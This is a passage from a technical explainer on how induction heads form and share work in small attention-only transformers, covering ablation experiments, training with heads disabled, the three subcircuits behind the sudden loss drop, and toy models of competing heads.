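$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

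The variable ξ is 1 when a head is on and 0 when it is off. This score takes little compute, but like the knock-out test, it measures a head's importance while the other heads are still present.

In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at different stages of training. During the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score, so some heads had become unimportant during training.

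More recent work suggests that large models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each able to do the same task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 language models an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained only the gates, once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them. A head that stays on under pressure to remove it counts as helpful. On a grammar task, 68–73% of heads were helpful in at least one of ten fits of the gates, but at most 1.5% were helpful in all ten. Which heads a model needs evidently depends on which others remain. On mathematical problems, 18–38% of heads were helpful in every fit, so heads were less able to substitute for one another.

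Even a large knock-out effect doesn't show that a component is specific to a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, an unreviewed preprint, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits. This problem doesn't arise in Singh and colleagues' network, which has only one task to perform.

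### How the two layers are connected

Knock-out ablation is also misleading in the first layer. Singh and colleagues used attention patterns to identify heads 1, 2 and 5 there as previous-token heads. They then used two ablations to find out what the first-layer heads supply to the second layer.

Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps the second layer's attention patterns fixed, so any damage comes from a change in what the second-layer heads copy. A value-preserving ablation instead keeps the second layer's value vectors fixed, so any damage comes from the heads attending to the wrong positions.

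| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy, patterns preserved | Accuracy, values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads matter mainly for matching, as expected. The other five matter mainly for copying, which they support through V-composition. The minimal induction circuit doesn't need this support, so the trained network's circuit is more elaborate.

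In the table, removing five heads with patterns preserved does more damage than removing all eight, so the three previous-token heads apparently hurt performance when the other five are missing. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they left only one second-layer head on. Removing a previous-token head while preserving the patterns sometimes improved performance, perhaps because these heads also add unhelpful information to the values.

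To trace the connections between individual heads, the researchers left on one second-layer head at a time and knocked out the first-layer heads one by one. Only Head 2 had a strong effect, which again seemed to be a result of redundancy. They therefore kept just one head in each layer and tested all 64 pairs. With the values preserved, six pairs formed a working circuit:

| Previous-token head (layer 1) | Induction heads it can support (layer 2) |
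|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 3 |

The best pair, first-layer Head 2 with second-layer Head 3, reached 90% accuracy. A previous-token head can work with several induction heads, and vice versa. Second-layer Head 3 can use any of three previous-token heads, but second-layer Head 2 can use only one. These pairings also explain why first-layer Head 2 was the only one that stood out in the knock-out test.

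Singh and colleagues compared this map with a composition score, the kind of measure Elhage and colleagues had used to gauge from the weights how strongly a later head reads from an earlier one. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\left\|W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}\right\|_F}{\left\|W_K^{(2)}\right\|_F\left\|W_O^{(1)}\right\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score picked out the most important connections, including those from first-layer Head 2 to second-layer Heads 1 and 3, but the overall picture was much noisier than the one from ablation. One likely reason is that the score counts every direction in which the weights overlap, whether or not the network uses it on real inputs. It also ignores where the earlier head attends, which determines whether the information is about the preceding token at all.

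### Redundancy, self-repair and relearning

A network can compensate for the loss of a head in different ways. With additive redundancy, the remaining heads work as before, and their combined output is still enough for the network to perform well. This is the natural explanation for the results in the second layer of Singh and colleagues' network. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one doesn't change what the others compute, and there is no later attention layer to compensate. At most, a rescaling before the output could make up a little of the loss.

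Deeper models may also self-repair, meaning that a later layer changes what it does when an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from ordinary redundancy, but a knock-out test may find only a small effect in either case. Keep-one ablation can't tell the two apart either, because later layers can also compensate for the missing heads, and that compensation counts towards the score of the head that remains.

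Researchers can detect self-repair by ablating a head while fixing the outputs of later components at their values in the intact network. If this does more damage than ablating the head alone, those components had been compensating. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, an unreviewed preprint, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this test to confirm that certain heads in GPT-2 small, an older language model, act as backups. They also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. In such cases, no score based only on the intact network and on removing one head at a time can tell the two apart.

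They ablate each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and check whether the effect grows. They measure the effect as a change in the logits rather than in accuracy, which helps separate the two kinds of compensation. If heads add fixed amounts to the logits, removing one has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Removing a dormant backup has little effect while the main heads are present and a much larger effect once they are gone.

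Relearning requires further training, which changes the weights of other heads so that they do what the removed head did. Neither knock-out nor keep-one ablation can detect it, because both leave the weights unchanged. A poor keep-one score therefore doesn't mean that a head can't learn the task. Head 6 gets only 29% of the answers right when it is the only second-layer head left on in the trained network, yet it learns the task almost perfectly if the other seven are off from the start of training.

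## What happens when heads are missing from the start of training

Singh and colleagues trained eight networks from the same random starting weights. In each one, they left a different second-layer head on and switched off the other seven throughout training. All eight first-layer heads stayed on. Every network, not just the one with head 6, matched the full network's near-perfect training performance, though each went through its phase change slightly later.

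The network therefore doesn't need any particular second-layer head to learn this task, but it learns faster with more second-layer heads. The first result isn't very surprising, because the heads differ only in their random weights before training. It is more informative that the network learned the task from all eight starts.

The single-head runs don't show whether one first-layer head would be enough, although *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how induction heads form in a similar attention-only network with one head in each layer. The runs also don't show whether one head could learn a harder task, with more items to match and more labels to copy. Singh and colleagues report only training performance for these runs, so the networks could have memorised some of the sequences. However, the loss falls suddenly after a plateau, as it does in the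 full network, which suggests that the single heads learned induction too.

The paper includes no run in which only Head 3 is missing. In the closest experiment, Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to split its attention equally between the correct and incorrect labels throughout training, so it could not help distinguish them. The network still went through its usual phase change using the other seven heads.

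### The race between heads

When each second-layer head is trained with the others turned off, head 3 learns fastest. It is also the first to emerge in the full network and ends up the strongest there. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss, much like the pathways in the simplified networks that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen analyzed in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022). They also compare the single heads to lottery tickets, which are small parts of a network that can solve a task largely because of their random starting weights.

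In the simplest kind of race, each head learns at its own pace, unaffected by the others, so the heads should emerge in the full network in the same order as they learn when trained alone. Head 3 fits this prediction, but Head 1 does not. Five of the other seven heads learn faster than Head 1 when trained alone, yet only Head 3 emerges before it in the full network.

Singh and colleagues think Head 3 may help Head 1 form sooner. All second-layer heads read from the same first layer, so one head's progress can easily affect another's. In the finished network, Head 1 can use two of the three previous-token heads that Head 3 can use. If Head 3 had already helped train those two, Head 1 would have less to learn than it does alone. This is a guess, because the researchers mapped the connections only at the end of training, and the two heads may have started sharing inputs later in training.

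### Results from five random starts

Singh and colleagues repeated the single-head training from five random starts, which gave them 40 heads to compare. They defined a head's learning time as the number of sequences the network trains on before its loss falls below 0.4 log 2, or about 0.28 nats. This threshold is 40% of the plateau loss and corresponds to a probability of about 76% for the correct label.

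Heads that learn quickly when trained alone tend to end up stronger in the full network, so Head 3's success is not specific to one random start. This correlation is weaker than the one between a head's strength and its keep-one accuracy, which is to be expected even if the starting weights matter a great deal. Strength and keep-one accuracy are measured on the same head in the same finished network, and a head that attends to the correct label will usually have high keep-one accuracy. Learning time is measured in a separate run, in which the head's weights develop differently.

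The 40 heads also come from only five full networks. Heads in the same network share a first layer and influence one another, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent heads would. Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference to the results, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the starting weights.

Induction strength can also be a misleading way to rank heads, because a head that scores low may contribute in some other way. In a similar small model, described in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), removing one second-layer head with low induction strength substantially reduced performance, while removing any of the others had little effect.

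### Training with two heads

To see how Head 3 affects the others, Singh and colleagues trained seven more networks, each with Head 3 and one other second-layer head left on. The loss curves came very close to the full network's, so one extra head provided most of the speed-up that seven provide. But the order of the phase changes in these runs still didn't match the order in which the heads emerge in the full network. The researchers suggest that interactions among three or more heads may explain the difference.

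The loss curve may also be the wrong thing to compare. In a network with two heads, Head 3 could cause most of the fall in the loss, and the timing of that fall would then be weak evidence of when its partner becomes an induction head. Plotting the partner's induction strength over the same run would show this more directly.

All seven pairs also include Head 3, the fastest head. Eight heads can form 28 pairs, and testing the other 21 would show whether a second head speeds up any partner or only does so when the pair includes Head 3.

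### Do later heads correct the errors of earlier ones?

Once Head 3 has formed, the remaining loss comes from the sequences it handles badly. Later heads may form to reduce that loss. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis. It could explain why Head 1 emerges so early in the full network, since correcting Head 3's errors requires less learning than solving the whole task. They tested the hypothesis in four ways.

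They began with the 1,553 training sequences (about 2% of the total) that the trained network gets wrong when Head 3 is the only second-layer head left on. A head that had specialised in these sequences should do better on them than it does overall, but the heads tended to do worse. Head 5, for example, got 56.41% of them right, compared with 64.65% of all sequences. These sequences seem to be harder for the other heads too, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

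However, this test counts only outright errors. A second head could also reduce the loss on sequences that Head 3 gets right with low confidence, and the test would not detect that.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of training alongside Head 3 from the difficulty of the sequences. A better comparison would use two versions of the same head, one trained with Head 3 and one trained alone, at checkpoints with the same overall accuracy. If the version trained with Head 3 did better on the 1,553 sequences, that would support the hypothesis.

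For the second test, Singh and colleagues again gave each head a perfect attention pattern and counted its copying errors for each label. The results support the hypothesis. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying labels 1 and 3, but heads 1 and 5, which emerge later, made almost no errors on them.

Head 5 may not be especially good at copying labels 1 and 3, though. Most heads are still far from perfect at copying even with a perfect attention pattern, so Head 5 presumably makes most of its errors on the other three labels. It may simply be biased towards outputting labels 1 and 3, whichever label it attends to. That bias would still help to make up for Head 3's weakness, but much more crudely.

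For the third test, the researchers repeated the first one with perfect attention patterns. Head 3 then got only 58 sequences wrong. The results were promising for Head 1 but not for the others. Head 7, for instance, got 44.83% of the 58 right, compared with 70.70% overall. Singh and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The sample is also small, since a head that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about five percentage points on 58 independent sequences.

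The fourth test trains heads in pairs. If each later head only corrected Head 3's errors, training it with Head 3 should have reproduced the order in which the heads emerged. It didn't, so Singh and colleagues count this as evidence against the hypothesis, although the problem with comparing loss curves applies here too.

They conclude that they "cannot convincingly argue for or against" the hypothesis and discuss it only in an appendix. A narrower version fits the results better, which is that the heads may divide some of the copying by label, even though the same sequences are hard for all of them to match.

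### Why extra heads could speed up learning

Extra heads could help in at least three ways. They give the network more random starts, they add gradient to the parts that all heads share, and they enlarge the second layer's output.

The full network may learn faster than a typical network with one second-layer head partly because it can benefit from whichever of its eight randomly initialized heads starts best. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Head 3 learns more slowly alone than in the full network, even though it starts with exactly the same weights in both.

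The second possibility involves the first layer and the vectors for the labels, which every second-layer head uses. The second layer's output *o* is the sum of the outputs *oₕ* of its heads. The gradient that reaches the residual stream *r* through these heads is therefore also a sum:

$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\right)_{\text{heads}}=\sum_h\left(\frac{\partial o_h}{\partial r}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}$$

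With one head on, only one term remains. But a larger gradient does not necessarily speed up learning here, because Singh and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Doubling every gradient would leave the steps almost unchanged. To speed up learning, the extra heads would have to improve the gradient's direction or make it more consistent between batches.

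Clamping the attention pattern of one or several first-layer heads to the preceding token barely changed when the phase change happened. Learning that pattern sooner would therefore hardly help, but extra gradient could still speed up learning in other shared parts, such as the weights that determine what the first layer writes into the residual stream.

The third possibility is that several heads together produce a large enough output sooner. Suppose that only two labels compete and that each of *n* heads gives the correct one a lead of *m* logits. The loss is then

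$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-nm}\right)$$

and it reaches 0.4 log 2 when *nm* is about 1.14. A single head needs a lead of 1.14 logits, two heads need 0.57 each, and eight need only 0.14 each. If the heads improve in parallel, eight will get there first. Adam would strengthen this effect, because it tends to give all weights steps of similar size, however small their gradients are.

On this account, going from two equal heads to eight should still save a noticeable amount of time, but the networks with two heads were almost as fast as the full network. The weaker heads may contribute too little to make a difference, or the second head may provide something that further heads don't add to.

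Switching off a head removes its random start, its gradient and its output all at once, so the published runs cannot separate these explanations. The following experiments could:

| Change to training | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Start all eight second-layer heads with Head 3's weights | The heads would receive identical updates and stay identical. If the network still learned as fast as the full one, varied starts would be unnecessary. |
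| Leave all eight on, but stop the gradient from seven of them before it reaches the shared parts | If learning slowed to the speed of Head 3 alone, the speed-up would come from the extra gradient. |
| Leave only Head 3 on and multiply its output by a constant | If it caught up with the full network, a larger output would be enough. |
| Train a single head with as many weights as eight | If it learned as fast as the full network, the number of weights would matter more than the number of heads. |
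| Switch the other seven heads on only during the plateau, or only after it | The comparison would show at what stage extra heads help. |

*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) comes close to comparing one large head with several small ones. It trains two-layer models with 1 to 32 heads per layer to continue repeated patterns, all with a residual stream of width 256. In the usual transformer design, the heads get narrower as their number grows, so the total number of attention weights stays the same. Ablation has the opposite limitation, since each remaining head keeps its size but the layer loses weights. The models also contain MLPs, which may take over part of the task.

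### Larger models and language data

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment, with heads switched off from the first training step, in a larger transformer or one trained on language. In the closest studies, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) trains language models with up to a billion parameters but ablates heads only at evaluation, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) keeps all the heads but suppresses copying throughout the training of models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters by leaving some predictions out of the loss.

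*Patterning* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, shows that the number of induction heads can change without a change in architecture. The study varied how much weight training gave to tokens that form induction patterns. Suppressing these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them more weight made induction heads form sooner and attend more strongly to the right positions. Models trained normally had one induction head, or sometimes two, while those trained with more weight on these tokens often had three.

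The number of duplicates therefore seems to depend partly on how much induction helps on the training data. But the experiment cannot show that the extra heads speed up learning, because the heavier weighting could cause both the extra heads and the faster learning.

The timing of an intervention can matter too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave induction examples more weight for short periods of training. Induction heads formed faster when this was done between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, but the same change outside the critical period could delay or prevent learning. If timing matters in a similar way for removing heads, removing Head 3 halfway through the phase change could do more damage than training without it from the start, because other parts of the network would already have begun to depend on it.

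## The three subcircuits behind the sudden drop in the loss

Switching heads off shows how many a network needs, but not why the loss plateaus and then drops. To find out, Singh and colleagues clamped some steps of the circuit throughout training and watched how the network learned the rest. If the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, the remaining steps were probably delaying each other. If it fell smoothly from the start, they treated the remaining steps as a single part.

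Three subcircuits are behind the sudden drop in the loss. Researchers already suspected that two of them, the first layer and the matching of queries to keys, were involved. The third, copying, is a new finding, and most earlier work had assumed it was easy.

### Why parts that multiply start slowly

The idea behind the test comes from the toy model with three learned vectors *a*, *b* and *c*. Its loss is

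$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2$$

where the starred vectors are the targets. Singh and colleagues adapted it from an earlier model with two vectors, and later work extends it to networks that can learn two competing strategies. The gradient for one entry of *a* is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}=-\sum_{j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)b_jc_k$$

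Every term contains an entry of *b* and an entry of *c*, so at the origin, where all three vectors are zero, none of them changes.

The origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Suppose each vector is a single number and the target is 1, so the loss at the origin is ½. Raising all three numbers to a small value ε lowers the loss slightly, to ½(1 − ε³)². If one of them moves to −ε instead, the loss rises slightly, to ½(1 + ε³)². Moving all three numbers to 0.01 lowers the loss by only about 0.000001. With two numbers instead of three, the same move lowers it by about 0.0001, a hundred times as much.

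A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how long it takes to escape. Suppose all the factors start at the same small value *x*₀ and follow the gradient in continuous time. They then stay equal, and each one changes at the following rate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one factor:}\quad & dx/dt = 1-x\\
\text{two factors:}\quad & dx/dt = x\,(1-x^2)\\
\text{three factors:}\quad & dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)
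\end{aligned}$$

The bracket is the remaining error, and the *x* or *x*² in front of it comes from the other factors. With two factors, *x* at first grows exponentially and escapes after a time of about ln(1/*x*₀). With three, the growth is even slower at the start, and the escape takes about 1/*x*₀. For *x*₀ = 0.01, these estimates are 4.6 and 100. Solving the equations exactly gives:

| Factors | Time until the product reaches 0.5 | Time the product takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
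|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Three | 99 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about the same time in every case. Adding a third factor makes the wait before the rise about 20 times longer, which is the main reason the rise looks sudden.

In their model with full vectors, Singh and colleagues found that clamping only *c* to its target sped up learning, but the loss still plateaued and then dropped. When they clamped both *b* and *c*, the loss curve was smooth. They therefore looked for parts of the transformer that learn just as smoothly once everything else is in place.

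The curve can also be smooth when more than one part remains. In the two-factor example, starting both factors at 0.5 instead of 0.01 almost entirely removes the plateau, even though the factors still depend on each other. The test therefore finds only parts that noticeably delay one another when training starts from the network's actual initial weights.

### Clamping the circuit step by step

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps, shown here for the sequence "A 0 B 1 A":

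| Step | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attend to the previous token | A first-layer head reads from the preceding position | Position 2 reads from position 1 |
| 2. Copy the previous token | The same head writes what it read into the residual stream | Position 2 now holds "preceded by A" |
| 3. Route queries, keys and values | The second-layer head reads each from the right subspace | The query comes from the last A, the key from "preceded by A" and the value from the 0 |
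| 4. Match | The head compares the query with the keys | The query fits position 2 |
| 5. Copy to the output | The head turns the value into a logit | The logit of 0 rises |

Routing is split between matching, which needs the queries and keys, and copying, which needs the values. The experiments focus on the circuit through second-layer Head 3, the strongest induction head.

Singh and colleagues began with step 1, fixing the attention pattern of one first-layer head, Head 2, so that every token attended only to the one before it. The phase change still occurred and had a similar shape, even though this attention pattern is a popular progress measure for induction heads.

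The researchers then clamped the whole first layer by supplying the copied information as well. This takes two forward passes, because the second layer must be able to read the information regardless of which subspaces it uses. In the first pass, the second layer receives "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A". Positions 2 to 4 hold the preceding token, as if a perfect previous-token head had put it there, and position 5 still holds the query. The researchers record the resulting attention patterns. In the second pass, the second layer uses these patterns but reads its values from the original sequence.

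A phase change still occurred, but it was much sharper, lasting about 75,000 sequences compared with 200,000 in the unclamped network. (The paper calls these "iterations", but they must be sequences, because an ordinary run of a million sequences in batches of 32 has only 31,250 training steps.) The first layer therefore accounts for a good part of the delay, and some of the later steps must still be delaying each other.

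This clamp makes the task easier by supplying the token and the information about its predecessor in separate passes. In an ordinary network, the two are added together in the same vector, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. Singh and colleagues point out that the phase change is more significant because it remains despite this simplification. But the clamp also creates an extra match that might make learning slightly harder. Position 5 keeps its A, so a query for A matches its own position as well as position 2. An ordinary previous-token head would mark position 5 with the label before it instead.

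The researchers clamped the whole matching step by fixing Head 3's attention pattern so that the query attended only to the correct label. The network then only had to learn to copy that label to the output. The loss fell in a smooth exponential curve, so copying seems to be a single subcircuit.

Next they clamped copying and let the network learn the match. They used Head 3's raw attention scores, before the softmax, as the output logits for the two labels in the context. All other labels received a logit of −1,000,000,000, which in effect rules them out. The loss plateaued briefly and then dropped quickly, which took about 50,000 sequences. Matching therefore still contains parts that delay each other. This clamp also gives the network a head start, because it never has to learn that the answer is one of the two labels in the context.

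Finally, Singh and colleagues clamped both the first layer and copying, which left only the routing of queries and keys and the match to learn. The loss curve became closer to an exponential, although they describe it more cautiously than the curve for copying.

From these results they derive three subcircuits:

| Subcircuit | Steps |
|---|---|
| First layer | Attending to the previous token and copying it |
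| Matching | Routing queries and keys, and comparing them |
| Copying | Routing values and copying the label to the output |

The evidence is strongest for copying, which the researchers isolated and found to be learned smoothly. They never isolated the first layer. That would require letting it learn while the rest of the circuit already worked, but fixing Head 3's attention pattern bypasses the previous-token head. The evidence for treating the first layer as one part is therefore indirect. Clamping it shortens the phase change, and clamping it together with copying removes most of the plateau that remains when only copying is clamped.

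The number of subcircuits also depends on how finely the researchers divided the circuit. For example, none of their clamps separates the routing of queries and keys from the comparison, so a different set of clamps might split matching further. Singh and colleagues report that the main result held for all five random starts, but all the runs used the same small model and task. In the abstract they present the interaction of the three subcircuits as the cause of the phase change, but in the discussion they write only that it "may explain" the change.

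### A head that matches only partly

A perfect match is artificial, since a real head improves gradually. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped one second-layer head to an imperfect match and left the other seven on. An induction strength of 0.4, for example, means the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the correct label and 0.3 on the incorrect one.

At full strength, the loss fell smoothly, as before. At lower strengths it fell more slowly, and at zero the usual phase change returned. This is roughly what the toy model predicts, because the gradient for learning to copy increases with how good the match already is.

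Surprisingly, learning was also smooth at a strength of −1, where the head attends only to the wrong label. Singh and colleagues call such a head an "anti-induction" head. The network learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one. The toy model has a similar solution, because reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves their product unchanged.

However, suppressing the wrong label works less well in the transformer. When the clamped strength was −0.8, the network was less reliable on label pairs it had not seen in training. With five possible labels, the correct one also has to beat the three that don't appear in the context. With only two labels, ruling out one leaves the other, and in that version of the task Singh and colleagues did sometimes find anti-induction heads in ordinary training. They suggest that with more labels the solution is possible but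 hard to learn, because imperfect versions of it don't generalise well.

This is another reason not to judge heads by induction strength alone. A head with a strongly negative score can help the network find the right answer, as long as other heads copy both labels.

### More classes and more labels

The subcircuits also help explain how the training data affect the timing of the phase change. The network learns later if the data contain more classes of characters or more possible labels. To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues trained matching and copying separately on the same data, with the rest of the circuit clamped.

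| Change to the data | Matching alone | Copying alone | Unclamped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower | About the same | Later phase change |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Later phase change |

With only the first layer clamped, the network learned matching and copying together, and both changes slowed its learning. That run alone would not have shown which part was responsible.

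Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes require more precise matching, and more labels require more precise copying. Another, simpler reason for the effect of labels may be that the network gets less practice at copying each one. With 15 labels instead of five, each label is the correct answer in a fifteenth of the sequences rather than a fifth, so the network practices copying it a third as often.

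Part of the table follows from how the clamps work. When the first layer and copying are both clamped, the output depends on scores that compare the query image only with the images preceding the two labels. The labels don't enter this comparison, so adding more of them could hardly slow down matching. In an unclamped network, the labels share the residual stream with the information needed for matching, so a larger set of labels might interfere with matching, but the experiment cannot detect this. Its more informative findings are that matching slows down with more classes and that copying slows down with more labels.

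The effect of the number of labels on the full network was also less consistent than the main clamping results. From some random starts, the unclamped network learned the task with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

Singh and colleagues think the result could matter when developers choose a language model's vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lets the model fit more text into the same number of tokens, but it might make copying harder and delay the formation of induction heads. They did not test this on language, where some tokens are far more common than others, whereas the labels in the few-shot task all appear about equally often.

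### Why checkpoints hide the separate parts

The three-factor example shows why these parts are hard to see in an ordinary training run. Halfway through the long wait, at time 50, each factor has grown only from 0.01 to about 0.02. If a researcher takes that checkpoint and sets two of the factors to their correct value of 1, the loss is ½(1 − 0.02)², or 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the same measurement at the start of training. The third factor therefore appears to make almost no progress for a long time. But if the other two are held at 1 from the start, it gets halfway to its target in 0.7 units of time.

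Singh and colleagues had the same problem with the transformer's checkpoints, in which copying and the rest of the circuit both seemed to appear abruptly.

Reddy (2024) had already used progress measures to study a similar network in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that chose one of 32 labels. Each sequence contained eight labelled items and a target to classify. Accuracy rose slowly at first, as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the context, and then jumped.

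Reddy tracked four quantities. Two rose during the slow phase: how often the network predicted one of the labels in the context, and how much the target attended to labels in general. The other two, attention to the previous token in the first layer and to the correct label in the second, rose only at the jump. This timing cannot show whether the slow phase is needed for the jump, so Reddy tested it by changing how the network trained.

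In a simplified model with few adjustable parameters, Reddy prevented the target from favouring labels over items in general. The jump still occurred, so it doesn't require this preference. In the other test, every sequence contained every possible label, so the network gained nothing by learning to pick a label from the context. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. The slow phase therefore seems to help, at least in this network.

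Reddy explains the jump with three parameters. One, β, controls attention to the previous token in the first layer. Another, α, controls how strongly the second layer matches the target to the items. The third, ξ, measures how well the classifier recognises the labels. For *N* labelled items, the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the context is

$$z=\xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

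If all three parameters start at zero, only ξ has a gradient. It can lower the loss straight away by helping the classifier rule out labels that don't appear in the context. With *L* possible labels, the size of this gradient is

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

For 32 labels and eight items, the gradient is about 0.044. If every label appears in every sequence, *L* equals *N* and the gradient is zero, so the network starts at a saddle point, which fits the failed runs. If sequences leave out some labels, ξ slowly increases until α and β also have a useful gradient, and both then grow quickly.

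The subcircuits that Singh and colleagues describe overlap considerably with Reddy's, although they present them as a different set. The parameter β belongs to the first layer, α to matching and ξ to the last stage of copying. The main difference is that Reddy's simplified model assumes the attention heads put the copied information where later steps can use it, while Singh and colleagues include this routing among the parts the network has to learn. Reddy's evidence is also more than correlational, since the two tests changed the conditions of training.

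Reddy and Singh et al. also explain the abruptness differently. Reddy attributes it to nested softmax functions, which create cliffs in the loss. The toy model of Singh et al. has no softmax and still produces a sudden drop, so nesting is not necessary, though it could make the drop steeper in a real transformer.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this overall picture with a mathematical proof for a simplified transformer. The transformer's three main parameters control the output, the match and attention to the previous token, and correspond to Reddy's. When the researchers let only these three change during training, the loss followed almost the same curve as it did without this restriction, but slightly faster. They prove that the output always develops first, then the match, then attention to the previous token. The time for the output grows in proportion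 to the number of labelled items, and the time for the other two grows with the square of that number.

The output weights can start learning immediately because an untrained attention layer averages over the context, and this average contains a little of the correct label. The match has a weaker signal to learn from, because an untrained first layer passes on only a small share of the item before each label. Once the output and the match work, attention to the previous token improves quickly.

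This might also explain why Singh and colleagues gained so little from clamping that attention. Their sequences are short, and position 2 can attend only to itself and position 1, so an untrained head already gives about half its attention there to the preceding token. In a sequence of hundreds of tokens, that share would be tiny, and clamping could speed up training much more. That would fit Olsson and colleagues' earlier finding that language models developed in-context learning sooner when keys could include the preceding token.

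The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that all weights start at zero, the query always belongs to the last labelled item, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. Appending keeps every piece of information separate, much as the first-layer clamp does, so it is still unclear how much of the plateau in an ordinary transformer comes from learning to separate information that the layers have added together.

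## Theories of which head wins and why duplicates remain

Three subcircuits that delay one another can explain why an induction head appears suddenly, but not why Head 3 beats the other seven heads in its layer or why those seven remain partly useful afterwards. Singh and colleagues suggested that the heads race each other, an idea they took from a mathematical theory of much simpler networks. Later theories describe other ways heads compete or share work, but none models the few-shot network itself.

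### The neural race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyzed gated deep linear networks. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and switches called gates decide which parts of the network are active for each input. A pathway is one route from an input to an output. The experimenter sets the gates in advance, which keeps the learning equations simple. For the weights on one connection *e*, the equation is

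$$\tau\frac{dW_e}{dt}=\sum_{p\,\ni\,e}W_{\text{after}}^{\top}\,\mathcal{E}(p)\,W_{\text{before}}^{\top}$$

The sum covers every pathway *p* through the connection. The two *W* terms are the products of the pathway's weights before and after the connection, and τ sets the time scale. The error term is what remains to be learned after adding up the outputs of all pathways to the same destination.

The pathways compete because they learn from the same error. The fastest one removes the error that would have trained the others, so the others stop growing while they are still small. But pathways that share a connection also help each other, because each one adds to that connection's gradient.

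Saxe and colleagues worked this out for a network that translates between ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, giving 100 tasks. The network could use separate hidden weights for each task or share the same ones across all of them. At equal weight values, hidden weights that serve all 100 tasks learn 100 times as fast as weights that serve only one, so the shared solution tends to win. Once training covered about 40% of the input-output combinations, the network reliably learned the shared solution and could also handle combinations it had never seen.

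The race depends on small initial weights. With large initial weights, the loss fell smoothly, and the network learned its training tasks without a shared representation but failed on new combinations. In the few-shot network, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, which looks more like the behaviour with small weights.

All eight second-layer induction heads read from the same first layer and write to the same output, so these shared connections alone cannot explain why one head wins. The difference must come from the heads' random starting weights. A winner-take-all race also doesn't explain why duplicates remain.

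### What a shared first layer changes

Extending the three-factor model to several heads shows how much depends on sharing. This extension is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose first that each head *h* has three factors of its own, for the first layer, matching and copying:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_h a_hb_hc_h\Big)^2$$

During the plateau the remaining error is close to 1, so each head grows at a speed that depends only on its own factors. If all factors start at 0.01, a single head takes 99 time units to bring the output halfway to its target. Eight equal heads take 98, because adding up their outputs saves time only at the very end.

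Now suppose that all heads use the same first-layer factor *a*, while each keeps its own factors for matching and copying:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-a\sum_h b_hc_h\Big)^2$$

With *n* equal heads, whose private factors all have the value *x*, growth during the plateau follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=n\,x^2,\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=a\,x$$

All the heads now train *a*, and a larger *a* speeds up every head. If everything starts at *x*₀, and we ignore the slowdown as the output nears its target, the escape time for two or more heads is

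$$T\approx\frac{1}{x_0}\cdot\frac{\arctan\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

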